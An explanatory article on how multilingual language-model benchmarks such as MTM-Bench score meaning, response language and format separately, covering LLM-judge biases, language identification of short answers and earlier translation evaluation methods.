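# Scoring meaning, language and format separately: what a single benchmark score hides about language models

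## Three requirements in one answer

A benchmark is a standard test for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text in reply to text. It consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to compare models and to decide which changes to a model count as improvements. Many tasks have several requirements at once. An answer may have to give the right content, in a particular language, and in a particular form, such as one sentence or a bare number. A model can meet two of these requirements and miss the third, and a single pass or fail does not show which one it missed.

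*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish-speaking employee who writes an instruction in Spanish, supplies an email thread in English and wants a summary in Chinese for colleagues in China. An accurate summary in Spanish would be little use to those colleagues. Zhan and colleagues built MTM-Bench (the Multilingual Triplet Mismatch Benchmark) for cases like this, and it scores content, language and form separately.

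### From an answer to a 0 or a 1

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. It defines a test item as one question or problem, and an automated evaluation as one in which no human decides whether each answer is correct. Instead, a program may apply a fixed rule, or a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, may decide.

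*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, tests multi-step mathematical reasoning (the ability) with grade-school word problems (the task) scored by exact match (the metric). Under exact match, an answer counts as correct only if its text matches an expected string, ignoring at most trivial differences such as spacing or capitalization. Each item is scored 1 or 0, and the model's score is the average over all items. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring, 40.7% used only exact match, and 17.1% used LLM judges.

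### One notice, four answers

One item in MTM-Bench contains a short English notice that a workshop has moved from Room 401 to Room 327 and will still take place. The model must report this in one Chinese sentence. It may keep proper names as they are but must avoid English phrasing around them. The top row of the table shows the reference answer from Zhan and colleagues, and the other rows are made-up variants with one fault each.

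| Answer | Sense in English | Meaning | Language | Format | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 研讨会改到327室举行，并未取消。 | Workshop moves to Room 327, not cancelled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 研讨会改到401室举行，并未取消。 | Workshop moves to Room 401, not cancelled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The workshop has moved to Room 327 and will still take place. | (as written) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 研讨会改到327室举行。研讨会并未取消。 | Workshop moves to Room 327. Workshop not cancelled. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

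The column headings stand for three definitions. *Meaning correctness* is whether an answer conveys the right content, whatever its language or form. *Language correctness* is whether the answer is in the language that the task requires, the *response language*, which may differ from the language of the instruction or of the source text. *Format correctness* is whether the answer obeys the explicit rules on its form, here the limit of one sentence. Zhan and colleagues call them SemanticCorrect (SC), LangCorrect (LC) and ConstraintCorrect (CC), and multiply them for each answer:

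JS = SC × LC × CC

JS is *joint success*. Each factor is 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only when the answer meets all three requirements. An accurate answer in the wrong language scores 0. Over many answers, joint success is the share that meet all three requirements.

The definitions work only if the scorer applies each one independently. The English answer in the table names the right room, so it scores 1 for meaning even though the instruction was to write in Chinese.

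Suppose these four answers were a model's whole test. Its *component scores*, the averages for each requirement separately, would all be 75%, and its joint success would be 25%. Exact match against the reference answer would also give 25%. A looser rule that only searches each answer for "327" would give 75%, but two of the three answers it passed would have broken the instruction. Neither figure shows which requirements the model failed. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and seven of them give a joint score of 0.

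The causes matter because the faults have different consequences and need different repairs. Someone who relies on the answer with the wrong room will go to the wrong place. The English answer is accurate, but a reader who knows only Chinese can't understand it until it is translated. The two-sentence answer would be harmless in an email but might break a program that expects a single line. A model that always names the old room and a model that always replies in English would both have a joint success of 0 on this item, and only their *profiles*, the component scores side by side, would differ.

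The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check whether what they want to measure has sub-components and, if so, to measure these separately or at least keep them from distorting the result. It also warns that misread instructions and formatting errors may not show in an *aggregate score*, a single number that merges several requirements, tasks or languages, and it recommends reading the models' outputs. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they examined require specific output formats that can be hard for a model. A low score on such a benchmark may reflect trouble with the format more than with the subject. They suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

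### Earlier separate scores

Machine translation researchers faced this question long before chatbots. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the American ALPAC project, which in 1966 considered the "intelligibility" of translations separately from their "fidelity". The US defence research agency ARPA (now DARPA) adopted a similar split in the 1990s, after problems with its first evaluation in 1992. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that this first evaluation relied on panels of professional translators, who graded each output as if a human had translated it. The panels were hard to assemble and had great difficulty agreeing.

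ARPA replaced them with ordinary English speakers and two narrower questions. For *adequacy*, the raters read a professional translation split into fragments and judged how much of each fragment's information they could find in the machine's version. For *fluency*, they judged whether each sentence of the machine's version was good English, without reference to the professional translation and so without knowing whether the content was accurate. They gave each rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts a rating to a scale from 0 to 1, and a passage's score is the average over its fragments or sentences.

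The raters also took a multiple-choice comprehension test on the translated articles. In January 1994, among the fully automatic systems that translated from Japanese, LINGSTAT scored highest on comprehension (0.509) but lowest on fluency (0.114) and adequacy (0.147), a difference that an average of the three scores would have hidden.

The split later became less popular. Flamich and colleagues say this happened because adequacy and fluency lacked solid, widely accepted formal definitions, and because systems tuned only for accuracy against a reference translation turned out fluent anyway. But the two can still give different rankings. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of translation systems on human error annotations from 2023 and 2024. Adequacy and fluency favored different systems in 26% to 33% of the pairs, depending on the languages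 and the year.

Flamich and colleagues also proved that, under their definitions, such a conflict is almost unavoidable in translation. They define accuracy as closeness to a reference, and naturalness as how closely a system's output as a whole resembles text that people originally wrote in the target language. The best accuracy any system can reach never rises as the minimum required naturalness rises, and near that limit, improving one worsens the other. Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps this detail but sounds odd.

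The parallel with the workshop notice is only partial. Adequacy corresponds fairly well to meaning correctness, but fluency is a matter of degree, while language correctness is a yes-or-no question about which language the answer is in. The translation ratings had no counterpart to format correctness. The three requirements also don't conflict in the way that accuracy and naturalness do, since the reference answer meets all of them, so a model's failure on this item can't be explained by a conflict in the task.

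The best-known argument for giving language models in general several scores is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022). HELM tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, and scored each scenario, where possible, on seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Applying the metrics to the same scenarios was meant to reveal trade-offs, and it revealed some. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, more accurate models were worse calibrated. But most of HELM's metrics describe a model's behaviour over many answers, not conditions that a single answer must meet. HELM also covered only English at the time, so it did not address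 right answers given in the wrong language.

Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, took up exactly that question. The name stands for "Correct Concept, Correct Language". They used Llama models of three sizes and trained each one further on general-knowledge questions in a single language, then looked at how the models answered questions in that language and in others. Their measure, in its simpler form, is

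CoCo-CoLa ratio = right answers in the question's language ÷ (right answers in the question's language + right answers in English)

The full formula covers every other language, not only English. It excludes answers that are correct in both the question's language and the other language, because many names are spelled the same in several languages and can't be used to tell which language the model chose. The simpler form applies to questions whose correct answer differs between the question's language and English. It also assumes that a model that answers in the wrong language nearly always answers in English, as Rahmati and colleagues expected of models trained mostly on English.

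The paper reports the ratio alongside *cumulative accuracy*, the share of questions answered correctly in either language. With the smallest model and questions in French, cumulative accuracy was 52.66% for the version trained on English questions and 55.73% for the version trained on French questions, so by that measure their knowledge was about equal. Their CoCo-CoLa ratios were 13.47% and 88.58%. Multiplying each version's cumulative accuracy by its ratio gives roughly 7% and 49%, the scores they would have received if only French answers counted. A reader of those scores might well have concluded that the English-trained version lacked the knowledge to answer.

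The ratio has limits as a general tool. It counts only right answers, so a wrong answer in perfect French leaves it unchanged, and it doesn't measure format. It also assumes the answer should be in the question's language, so it doesn't cover the employee who writes in Spanish and needs an answer in Chinese.

### The design of MTM-Bench

Zhan and colleagues cite CoCo-CoLa as a forerunner. They add format as a separate requirement and let the languages vary independently. Each test case in their benchmark, MTM-Bench, has an instruction, a source text and a required response, each of which can be in English, Spanish or Chinese. The benchmark includes all 27 combinations. All three languages match in three combinations, only the instruction differs in six, only the source text in six, only the response in six, and all three differ in the last six. A researcher can therefore change the response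 language while keeping the other two fixed, and see how that change alone affects the scores.

English was chosen because it is the usual baseline, Spanish because it shares English's alphabet but differs in grammar and vocabulary, and Chinese because it has a different script and is distant from both. The required answers are short so that a stray foreign word is easy to spot. Each underlying question, or *base item*, has only one correct answer or target condition.

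The base items fall into three task families:

- **Semantic reversal.** The wording suggests one opinion and the writer means another, through irony, understatement or a closing remark that overturns what came before. In one item an essay appears to praise a professor, until it turns out that what looked like authority was often fear. The model must say yes or no in Spanish and add one brief reason. The right answer is no, the author is criticising the professor.
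- **Final-state extraction.** A short administrative text contains several times, places or names, and only the value left after all the corrections is valid. A seminar planned for Tuesday in Room 214, for example, goes online an hour later, and the model must output only the final schedule, in Chinese.
- **Language purity with update realization.** The model reports a change in the response language without leftovers from another one. The workshop notice belongs here. Names such as Zoom or Canvas may stay as they are, but "Room 327" in a Chinese answer counts as a language failure, because 327室 is available.

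Each family has 30 base items, each in all 27 language combinations, which makes 810 test cases per family and 2,430 per model. The room numbers, dates and names that define a task stay the same across the 27 versions, and only the ordinary words change language. Team members with native-level English and Chinese wrote the items in those two languages. They used GPT-5.4 and Google Translate for the Spanish versions and had no native or near-native Spanish speaker to check them. One author drafted each item and its variants, and a second checked that the correct answer held throughout and that no outdated value was accidentally valid.

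Zhan and colleagues ran the benchmark on 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Meta, ranging from LLaMA-3 (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). Each model received only the instruction, the source text and a question, with no worked examples, and had one attempt at each answer. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero where the provider allowed it. The models produced 48,600 answers in total, each judged separately on meaning, language and format.

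## Judging whether the meaning is right

Meaning is the hardest of the three requirements to check automatically, because a correct answer can take many forms. "The workshop moves to Room 327", "It's in Room 327 now, not 401" and 研讨会改到327室举行 all report the same change, and exact match against the reference answer would reject all three. Zhan and colleagues therefore combined fixed rules with an LLM judge.

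### From reference answer to verdict

Scoring in MTM-Bench begins with *prefilters*, simple rules that reject obvious failures. They catch empty answers, explicit non-answers, and some faults specific to a task family, such as answering "yes" when the reference answer is "no" or leaving out a required number.

The next step depends on the task family. For final-state extraction, a deterministic checker, a program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, looks for the last valid value. It accepts equivalent ways of writing that value, including in another language. If the final deadline were Friday at 4 PM, "viernes, 16:00" would count as correct. This method works because the answer is a date, place, name or similar value, which people can write in a limited number of ways.

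An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores meaning in semantic reversal and in reports of an update, because no list of accepted strings could cover every way of saying, for example, that an author is criticising a professor. The judge, one of Anthropic's smaller models, receives the test item, the reference answer or rubric, and the answer to be scored, but not the name of the model that wrote it. In semantic reversal, an answer must get both the author's attitude and its target right, so "the author criticises the students" would fail if the target were the professor. In an update report, the answer must state the main change accurately and contradict nothing. The judge accepts paraphrases and answers that leave out minor details. It replies with a single digit, 1 or 0.

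Its prompt also contains this instruction: "Judge only semantic correctness. Ignore language purity, code-switching, and formatting constraints." (Code-switching means mixing languages.) Separate rules, applied outside the judge, check whether the language and format are right.

### Why the judge has to ignore language and format

Without that instruction, a judge given an English answer to a task requiring Chinese might well reply 0 because the answer did not follow the request. The language check would also give 0, so the same fault would count twice. Suppose a model understands all 100 items but answers 20 of them in the wrong language, with no format errors. Independent scoring gives it 100% for meaning and 80% for language. A judge that lets language affect its verdict could give it 80% for both, and a reader would conclude that the model misunderstood a fifth of the items. Joint success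 is 80% either way, so it cannot be used to detect the judge's error.

Joint success does change when good language or format leads the judge to accept a wrong meaning. If the judge overlooks a wrong room number because the Chinese sentence is fluent and well formed, the answer passes all three requirements when it should have failed.

Other benchmarks have similar rules. *ReFormBench* (2026), which tests how reliably models correct the format of their answers, prompts its judge to ignore the answer's language unless language is part of the requirement being scored, in which case the judge must check it strictly.

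Instructing a judge to ignore language does not guarantee that it will. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked ten fairly small open-weight models questions in six languages and requested answers in each of the six. Their judge was M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained to evaluate text in many languages. Under its rubric, answering in a different language or mixing languages should not lower the score. The researchers then rated a sample of the answers themselves, without seeing the judge's scores.

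The judge agreed with them on 80.3% of the answers. Agreement was 81.5% when the answer was in the requested language, 74.3% when it was in another language and 70.2% when it mixed languages. This may mean that the judge did not fully follow the rubric. But the three groups contain different answers, not the same answers in different languages, so those in the wrong language may have been harder to judge.

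The judge did worst on multiple-choice questions, where it passed 66.0% of the answers and the human raters passed 37.9%. It accepted 55 answers in which the raters had marked the chosen option as wrong. A simple program that compared the option letter with the correct one matched the raters' verdict on the chosen option 98.1% of the time. The difference affected the study's conclusions, because models scored 19.8 percentage points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones by the program's count, but only 3.8 points higher by the judge's. Even the larger gap may be partly due to translation errors in the Hindi questions. These results support the decision in MTM-Bench to use a checker, not a judge, wherever the answer is a fixed value.

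A cleaner test of a scoring method changes one property of an answer at a time. Kang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* for OrderProbe, a benchmark that gives models a fixed four-character expression in Chinese, Japanese or Korean with its characters scrambled. Models must restore the order and explain what the expression means. The explanation gets several automatic scores. Semantic accuracy combines measures of how similar the explanation is to reference meanings, logical validity measures whether it is compatible with them, and information density is higher for explanations that say a lot in few words. For each of 400 items, the researchers constructed six outputs, each with a known property, and checked them by hand.

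| Constructed output | Semantic accuracy | Logical validity | Information density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 0.824 | 0.887 | 0.748 |
| Correct but wordy | 0.807 | 0.872 | 0.493 |
| Wrong character order, correct meaning | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.704 |
| Literal reading of the characters | 0.438 | 0.318 | 0.605 |
| Contradicts the real meaning | 0.366 | 0.185 | 0.561 |
| Unrelated invention | 0.174 | 0.121 | 0.318 |

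Restoring the wrong order lowers an output's semantic accuracy by 0.043, while contradicting the meaning lowers it by 0.458. Wordiness hardly affects semantic accuracy but cuts information density by a third. Each score therefore responds mostly to the fault it is meant to detect. These scores come from formulas and small specialised models, not from an LLM judge, so they are not direct evidence about Claude Haiku 4.5. The same design could test it as a judge by giving it the correct workshop report in Chinese, Spanish and English and checking whether all three get a 1.

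### When a judge scores several criteria at once

Many evaluations ask one judge for several scores in a single reply. Research on human raters, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces back to 1920, has found that a rater's general impression often influences such scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect. For example, an essay with elegant sentences may also get a high mark for its argument.

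*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the effect in 12 LLM judges that graded 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Some correlation between the five grades is legitimate, because good writers tend to be good at several things. The analysis therefore removed the differences that a statistical model could explain by essay quality, judge strictness and competency difficulty, then measured the correlation between what remained of the grades. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.19. When six of the cheaper judges graded each competency in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

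It is not yet clear whether LLM judges show more halo than people do. A first comparison suggested that they might, but it used LLM grades on the Portuguese essays and human grades on English ones. When Sunkavalli compared LLM and human grades on the same English essays, no LLM judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two trained human raters.

More direct evidence comes from changing which criteria a judge is given. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on a criterion judged alone with verdicts on the same criterion judged as part of a list. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed checklists, the judge Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Chance variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the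 same evaluation agreed at least 98% of the time. The checklists had up to ten criteria each. If each verdict had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, only about 30% of ten-item lists would have no changes, so the changes seem to be scattered over many criteria rather than concentrated in a few conversations.

*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar problem, "criteria entanglement bias", in which judges give similar scores on every dimension even when an answer is weaker on some. Judging each dimension independently reduces the problem but costs more. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that the more dimensions a rubric lists, the more they can interfere with each other.

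MTM-Bench avoids much of this, since its judge answers only one question and never scores language or format. But the judge still sees the answer's language and form, which can influence its verdict on meaning.

### Judges that are stricter in some languages

Even a judge that ignores whether an answer is in the right language can apply a different standard in each language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges rate the same questions and answers in 23 languages on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest ratings, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher ratings.

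The usual way of validating a judge can miss this. Researchers often measure *pairwise accuracy*, which is how often the judge prefers the better of two answers. If a judge adds half a point to every Hindi answer, its ranking of two Hindi answers doesn't change. In the study, pairwise accuracy was often above 90%. But a verdict of 1 or 0 depends on whether an answer reaches a fixed pass mark, so the extra half point can turn a 0 into a 1. When the researchers scored answers with reward models (models trained to output a numerical score) and applied one pass mark to all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

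The direction of the bias varies, however. On short factual questions about particular cultures, the judge that Yeom and colleagues used passed 14.0 percentage points fewer Hindi answers than the human raters did, and 11.3 points fewer Chinese ones, with no difference for English or Korean. Each figure is uncertain by roughly 10 points because there were only about 50 answers per language. Still, Hindi answers were scored generously in one study and apparently harshly in the other. The judges had different tasks, as one rated general quality and the other compared facts with a reference answer. Yeom and colleagues also counted unreadable or undecided judge replies as "incorrect", and these were most common for Hindi. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for each language and has to measure the bias for the particular judge and task.

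The closest evidence on Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026). Four judges compared pairs of answers to 419 instructions, each pair with a known better answer, in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78.9% in English and 74.3% in Chinese, counting ties as half right, and 14.2% of its verdicts changed between the English and Chinese versions. The other three judges also did best in English.

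Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments were less reliable in Chinese, but they didn't favour English text. When it compared a good English answer with a Chinese translation of the same answer, it called a tie 82.3% of the time, chose the Chinese 15.0% of the time and chose the English only 2.6% of the time.

These error rates don't carry over to MTM-Bench, because choosing between two answers is a different task from checking one against a reference, and many of the pairs were designed to mislead judges. But they are a reason for caution when a model's meaning score is a few points lower in Chinese than in English, since some of the gap may come from the judge. The human audit of MTM-Bench gives another reason. Among answers selected for close review, the auditors agreed with 96.1% of the meaning verdicts on English answers but only 89.3% on Chinese ones.

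### The same answers under a second judge

To find out how much their results depended on Claude Haiku 4.5, Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rescore all 32,400 answers in the two judged families. They left the verdicts on language and format unchanged. The table shows how many meaning verdicts changed and how much this changed average meaning correctness.

| Models | Answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change (points) |
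|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (3 models) | 4,860 | 270 | 30 | +4.9 |
| GPT (4 models) | 6,480 | 307 | 33 | +4.2 |
| Others (13 models) | 21,060 | 1,598 | 155 | +6.9 |
| All 20 | 32,400 | 2,175 | 218 | +6.0 |

The two sets of verdicts agree on 92.6% of the answers, but most of those were answers that both judges passed. The published averages imply that the original scoring marked about 4,200 answers as wrong in meaning. GPT-4.1 passed roughly half of them. (Some of the original rejections may have come from the prefilters and not from Claude Haiku 4.5.)

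Update reports account for 65.1% of the disagreements. The verdict changed for 9.6% of update report answers and 5.2% of semantic reversal answers. Update reports leave more room for judgment because the judge has to decide which details belong to the main change and which are minor.

Average meaning correctness on these answers rises by (2,175 − 218) / 32,400, or 6.0 percentage points, from about 87% to 93%. The ranking of the models by joint success hardly changes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981 between the two rankings (1 means identical order) and no model moving by more than two places. The judge therefore affects the level of the meaning score much more than it affects the order of the models.

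Whether meaning or language looks harder for the models depends on the judge. Over all three task families, average meaning correctness is 89.3% under the original scoring, slightly below language correctness at 90.5%. With GPT-4.1's verdicts, meaning correctness would be about 93.3%, clearly above language correctness. The measured effect of the response language also depends partly on the judge. The gap in joint success between the best and the worst response language is 11.3 points with the original verdicts and 9.0 with GPT-4.1's.

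Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in essay grading. The 12 judges' grades correlated about equally well with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average grades differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the Portuguese essays 137 points lower than the human reference on average, and it was the harshest of the 11 judges tested on a separate set of English essays. That fits its relative strictness in MTM-Bench, though grading essays is a different task and GPT-4.1 wasn't among the judges. Average grades can also change between versions of the same judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

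The rescoring can't show which judge is right. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also among the 20 models under test, so they may show *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour answers from itself or its relatives. Hiding the models' names helps, but a judge might still respond to a familiar style. Zhan and colleagues argue that if Claude Haiku 4.5 had favoured Claude models, those models should have gained least when GPT-4.1 replaced it as judge. Instead, the GPT models gained least. Favouritism by GPT-4.1 can't explain that, since it would have raised the GPT models' gain.

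The argument is weaker than it first appears, because the difference between the Claude and GPT models is only 0.7 points, and the Claude models did gain less than the 13 models from other developers, as self-preference would predict. Self-preference may not be the cause, though, since a model with few errors has little to gain. Over all three task families, the original scoring found meaning errors in about 8% of the Claude models' answers, 7% of the GPT models' and 13% of the others'.

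Being related to the judge doesn't always help a model, either. M-Prometheus-14B, the judge that Yeom and colleagues used, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, yet it undervalued that model's free-text answers more than any other model's. The counts from MTM-Bench show no clear favouritism, but they can't rule out a bias that both judges share, such as a bias towards the style of large commercial models. Replacing one judge with the other wouldn't remove that bias, and detecting it would require human verdicts broken down by model.

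## Checking whether the answer is in the required language

Many answers in MTM-Bench are only a few words long, and some rightly contain foreign words, such as the name Zoom in a Chinese sentence. A simple program can tell Chinese from English when given a paragraph or more, but scoring these answers requires identifying the language of very short texts and deciding which foreign words to accept. The Language Confusion Benchmark, from 2024, avoids short answers and uses automatic detection on longer ones. MTM-Bench uses a strict rule with a list of exceptions.

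### Pass rates for lines and words

*Language confusion* is a model's failure to write in the language that the user asked for or would expect. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and the Language Confusion Benchmark, which measures it in 15 languages. Some prompts are written in the language expected for the answer, while others are in English and ask for an answer in another language. A model may write the whole answer in the wrong language, switch for a few lines, or insert single foreign words into text that is otherwise in the right language.

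The benchmark relies on *language identification*, the automatic detection of the language in which a text is written. FastText, a small and fast classifier, recognises a language by its typical sequences of letters. It labels each line of an answer, and one line with the wrong label is enough for the answer to fail. If all the lines pass, another check searches for stray words. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian answers, it searches for English words from a dictionary. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it searches for characters from other scripts. The results give three scores:

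Line-level pass rate (LPR) = answers with no wrong-language line ÷ all answers

Word-level pass rate (WPR) = answers with no wrong-language line and no stray word ÷ answers with no wrong-language line

Language confusion pass rate (LCPR) = 2 × LPR × WPR ÷ (LPR + WPR)

The last formula, LCPR, is the harmonic mean of LPR and WPR, an average weighted toward the lower score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that should be in Arabic. Twenty contain a line in English, and 8 of the remaining 80 contain a stray English word. LPR is 80%, WPR is 72/80 or 90%, and LCPR is 84.7%. Only 72 of the 100 answers are entirely in Arabic, which is the product of LPR and WPR. LCPR can overstate the share of answers entirely in the required language because the harmonic mean of two rates is never lower than their product.

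WPR leaves out answers with a line in the wrong language, because an English line would otherwise also count as many stray English words. WPR can therefore be misleading on its own. Marchisio and colleagues imagine a model that should answer in Arabic but does so only once in 100 attempts, and answers in English the other 99 times. Its WPR is 100%, because the one Arabic answer contains no English words. Its LPR is 1% and its LCPR is 2%.

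In 2024, models differed greatly on this test. When the prompt and the expected answer were in the same language, GPT-4o had an average LPR of 98.9% and Llama 3 70B only 46.0%, mostly because Llama replied in English. When an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, GPT-4o's average fell to 92.4% and Llama 3 70B's to 30.3%.

LPR is still in use. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies it to models that receive worked examples in one language and must answer in another. The paper argues that an answer in the wrong language is not a valid output, so researchers cannot assess its quality. Zhan and colleagues, however, do score the meaning of such answers.

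A pass rate treats an answer with one English line the same as an answer entirely in English. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a graded measure, Language Confusion Entropy. They first estimate the share *p* of the text in each language, then compute

H = −Σ (1 − p) log p (expected languages) − Σ p log p (unexpected languages)

Text entirely in one expected language scores 0. With natural logarithms, text that is 90% in the expected language and 10% in another scores about 0.24. Across models and languages, the line-level version correlates strongly with LPR (−0.83, negative because more confusion means fewer passes). But Chen and colleagues count the language of the instruction as expected, as well as that of the response. Their measure is therefore better for describing how mixed a model's output is than for checking whether an answer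 is in a required language, such as German.

### A strict rule with exceptions

For MTM-Bench, Zhan and colleagues wrote a rule that works on answers of any length. An answer passes only if it contains no words or phrasing from another language, apart from items on an *allowlist* of numerals, single-letter labels, certain proper names and the names of platforms such as Zoom. The table shows some of their decisions.

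| Answer | Required language | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 327 | Chinese | 1 | Numeral |
| Room 327 | Chinese | 0 | "Room" is English |
| 327室 | Chinese | 1 | Chinese form |
| Rivera | Chinese | 1 | Name on the allowlist |
| Professor Rivera | Chinese | 0 | English title |
| Professor Rivera | Spanish | 0 | English spelling of the title |
| Profesor Rivera | Spanish | 1 | Spanish spelling |
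| Hall 2 | Spanish | 0 | "Hall" is English |
| el salón 2 | Spanish | 1 | Spanish form |

The two Spanish verdicts on Professor Rivera differ because of a single letter. A general-purpose language identifier would have very little evidence to use, but a rule that lists English titles and words for rooms can decide the case.

The verdict is still only 1 or 0, so Zhan and colleagues also compute a *contamination ratio* (CTR) for each answer:

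CTR = units from another language that are not on the allowlist ÷ all units

A unit is a word in the Latin alphabet, an unbroken run of Chinese characters, or a number. Suppose the Chinese answer to the earlier workshop notice has one English word left in it: 研讨会改到Room 327举行，并未取消。 Its five units are 研讨会改到, Room, 327, 举行 and 并未取消. Only "Room" counts as contamination, because the number is on the allowlist, so the ratio is 1/5, or 20%. The all-English answer, "The workshop has moved to Room 327 and will still take place", has 11 English words and a number, so its ratio is 11/12, or 92%. Both answers fail on language, but the first needs only one word replaced, while the second needs translating.

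The ratio can also differ between tasks that have similar pass rates. Averaged over the 20 models, 87.8% of answers passed on language in the language purity tasks and 88.8% in semantic reversal, but the average contamination ratios were 2.7% and 6.6%. If the answers that passed had a ratio of zero, as the definitions imply, the average failed answer had a ratio of about 22% in the language purity tasks and 59% in semantic reversal. Failures in the language purity tasks therefore more often involved leftover words, while those in semantic reversal more often involved most of the answer.

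Comparing the ratio between response languages is riskier because the program counts Chinese and Spanish differently. A run of Chinese characters of any length counts as one unit, while each Spanish word is its own unit. The Spanish sentence "El taller se traslada a Room 327 y no se cancela" has the same fault as the Chinese one, but it has 11 units, so its ratio is 9% instead of 20%. In Chinese answers, the program also counts every word in the Latin alphabet that is not on the allowlist, while in Spanish answers it looks only for certain kinds of English words, such as room words, month names and common function words. These differences may explain some of the gap between the reported averages, 6.7% for Chinese responses and 3.9% for Spanish ones.

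### Short answers

FastText is less reliable on short texts, so Marchisio and colleagues applied it only to sequences of more than four words. They also removed multiple-choice questions, prompts that a single word or phrase could answer, and requests for lists, code or equations. These criteria would have excluded most of the final-state extraction items in MTM-Bench.

Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) show in *What Language is This?* how badly language identification can fail. They trained fastText on Wikipedia text in 235 languages and tested it on other kinds of writing. They measured the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect identifier. Averaged over languages, fastText scored 0.849 on formal legal documents but 0.160 on short, informal sentences. Their own method, UniLID, scored 0.420 on the short sentences.

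These figures are worse than an evaluator would usually see, because the training set had only 500 texts per language. When Meister and colleagues trained fastText on a much larger collection, it scored 0.998 on the legal documents in 80 widely supported languages. Identifying the language of a paragraph of Spanish or Chinese is nearly a solved problem.

Some short answers, such as the number 327, are not in any particular language. In their instructions for human raters, Yeom and colleagues include the label "indeterminate" for numbers, formulas, option letters and short names that several languages share. The other labels cover answers in the requested language, answers in a different language, answers that substantially mix languages, and empty answers or refusals.

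MTM-Bench has no category for language-neutral answers, so they pass. This is fair to the user but makes the average harder to interpret. In 12 of the 30 final-state extraction items, the core of the answer is identical in all three languages. A model that could not write Chinese could pass the language check on those items by giving only the value. The language score for this task family, 94.8%, is therefore high partly because the answers contain so little language.

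### Shared alphabets and related languages

Checking which script an answer uses is simple and works even on single words, but it can't distinguish languages that share a script. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had an older model, Llama 3 8B, summarise news articles in eight languages without telling it which language to use. They measured errors both by script and with fastText.

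| Article language | Wrong by script (tokens) | Wrong by fastText (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 80.66% | 93.83% |
| Chinese | 85.92% | 98.90% |
| French | 0.24% | 47.14% |

fastText identified nearly half of the lines in the French summaries as being in another language. The script check detected almost none of them, presumably because the model had switched to English, which uses the same script as French. An explicit instruction to write in French reduced the fastText figure to 0.39%.

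The word check in the Language Confusion Benchmark has the same gap. It would probably pass "El taller se traslada a Room 327", because the line is mostly Spanish and "Room" contains no foreign characters. MTM-Bench marks that sentence as a failure. In languages with their own script, the word check searches only for English, so it would miss a Thai word in a Chinese answer.

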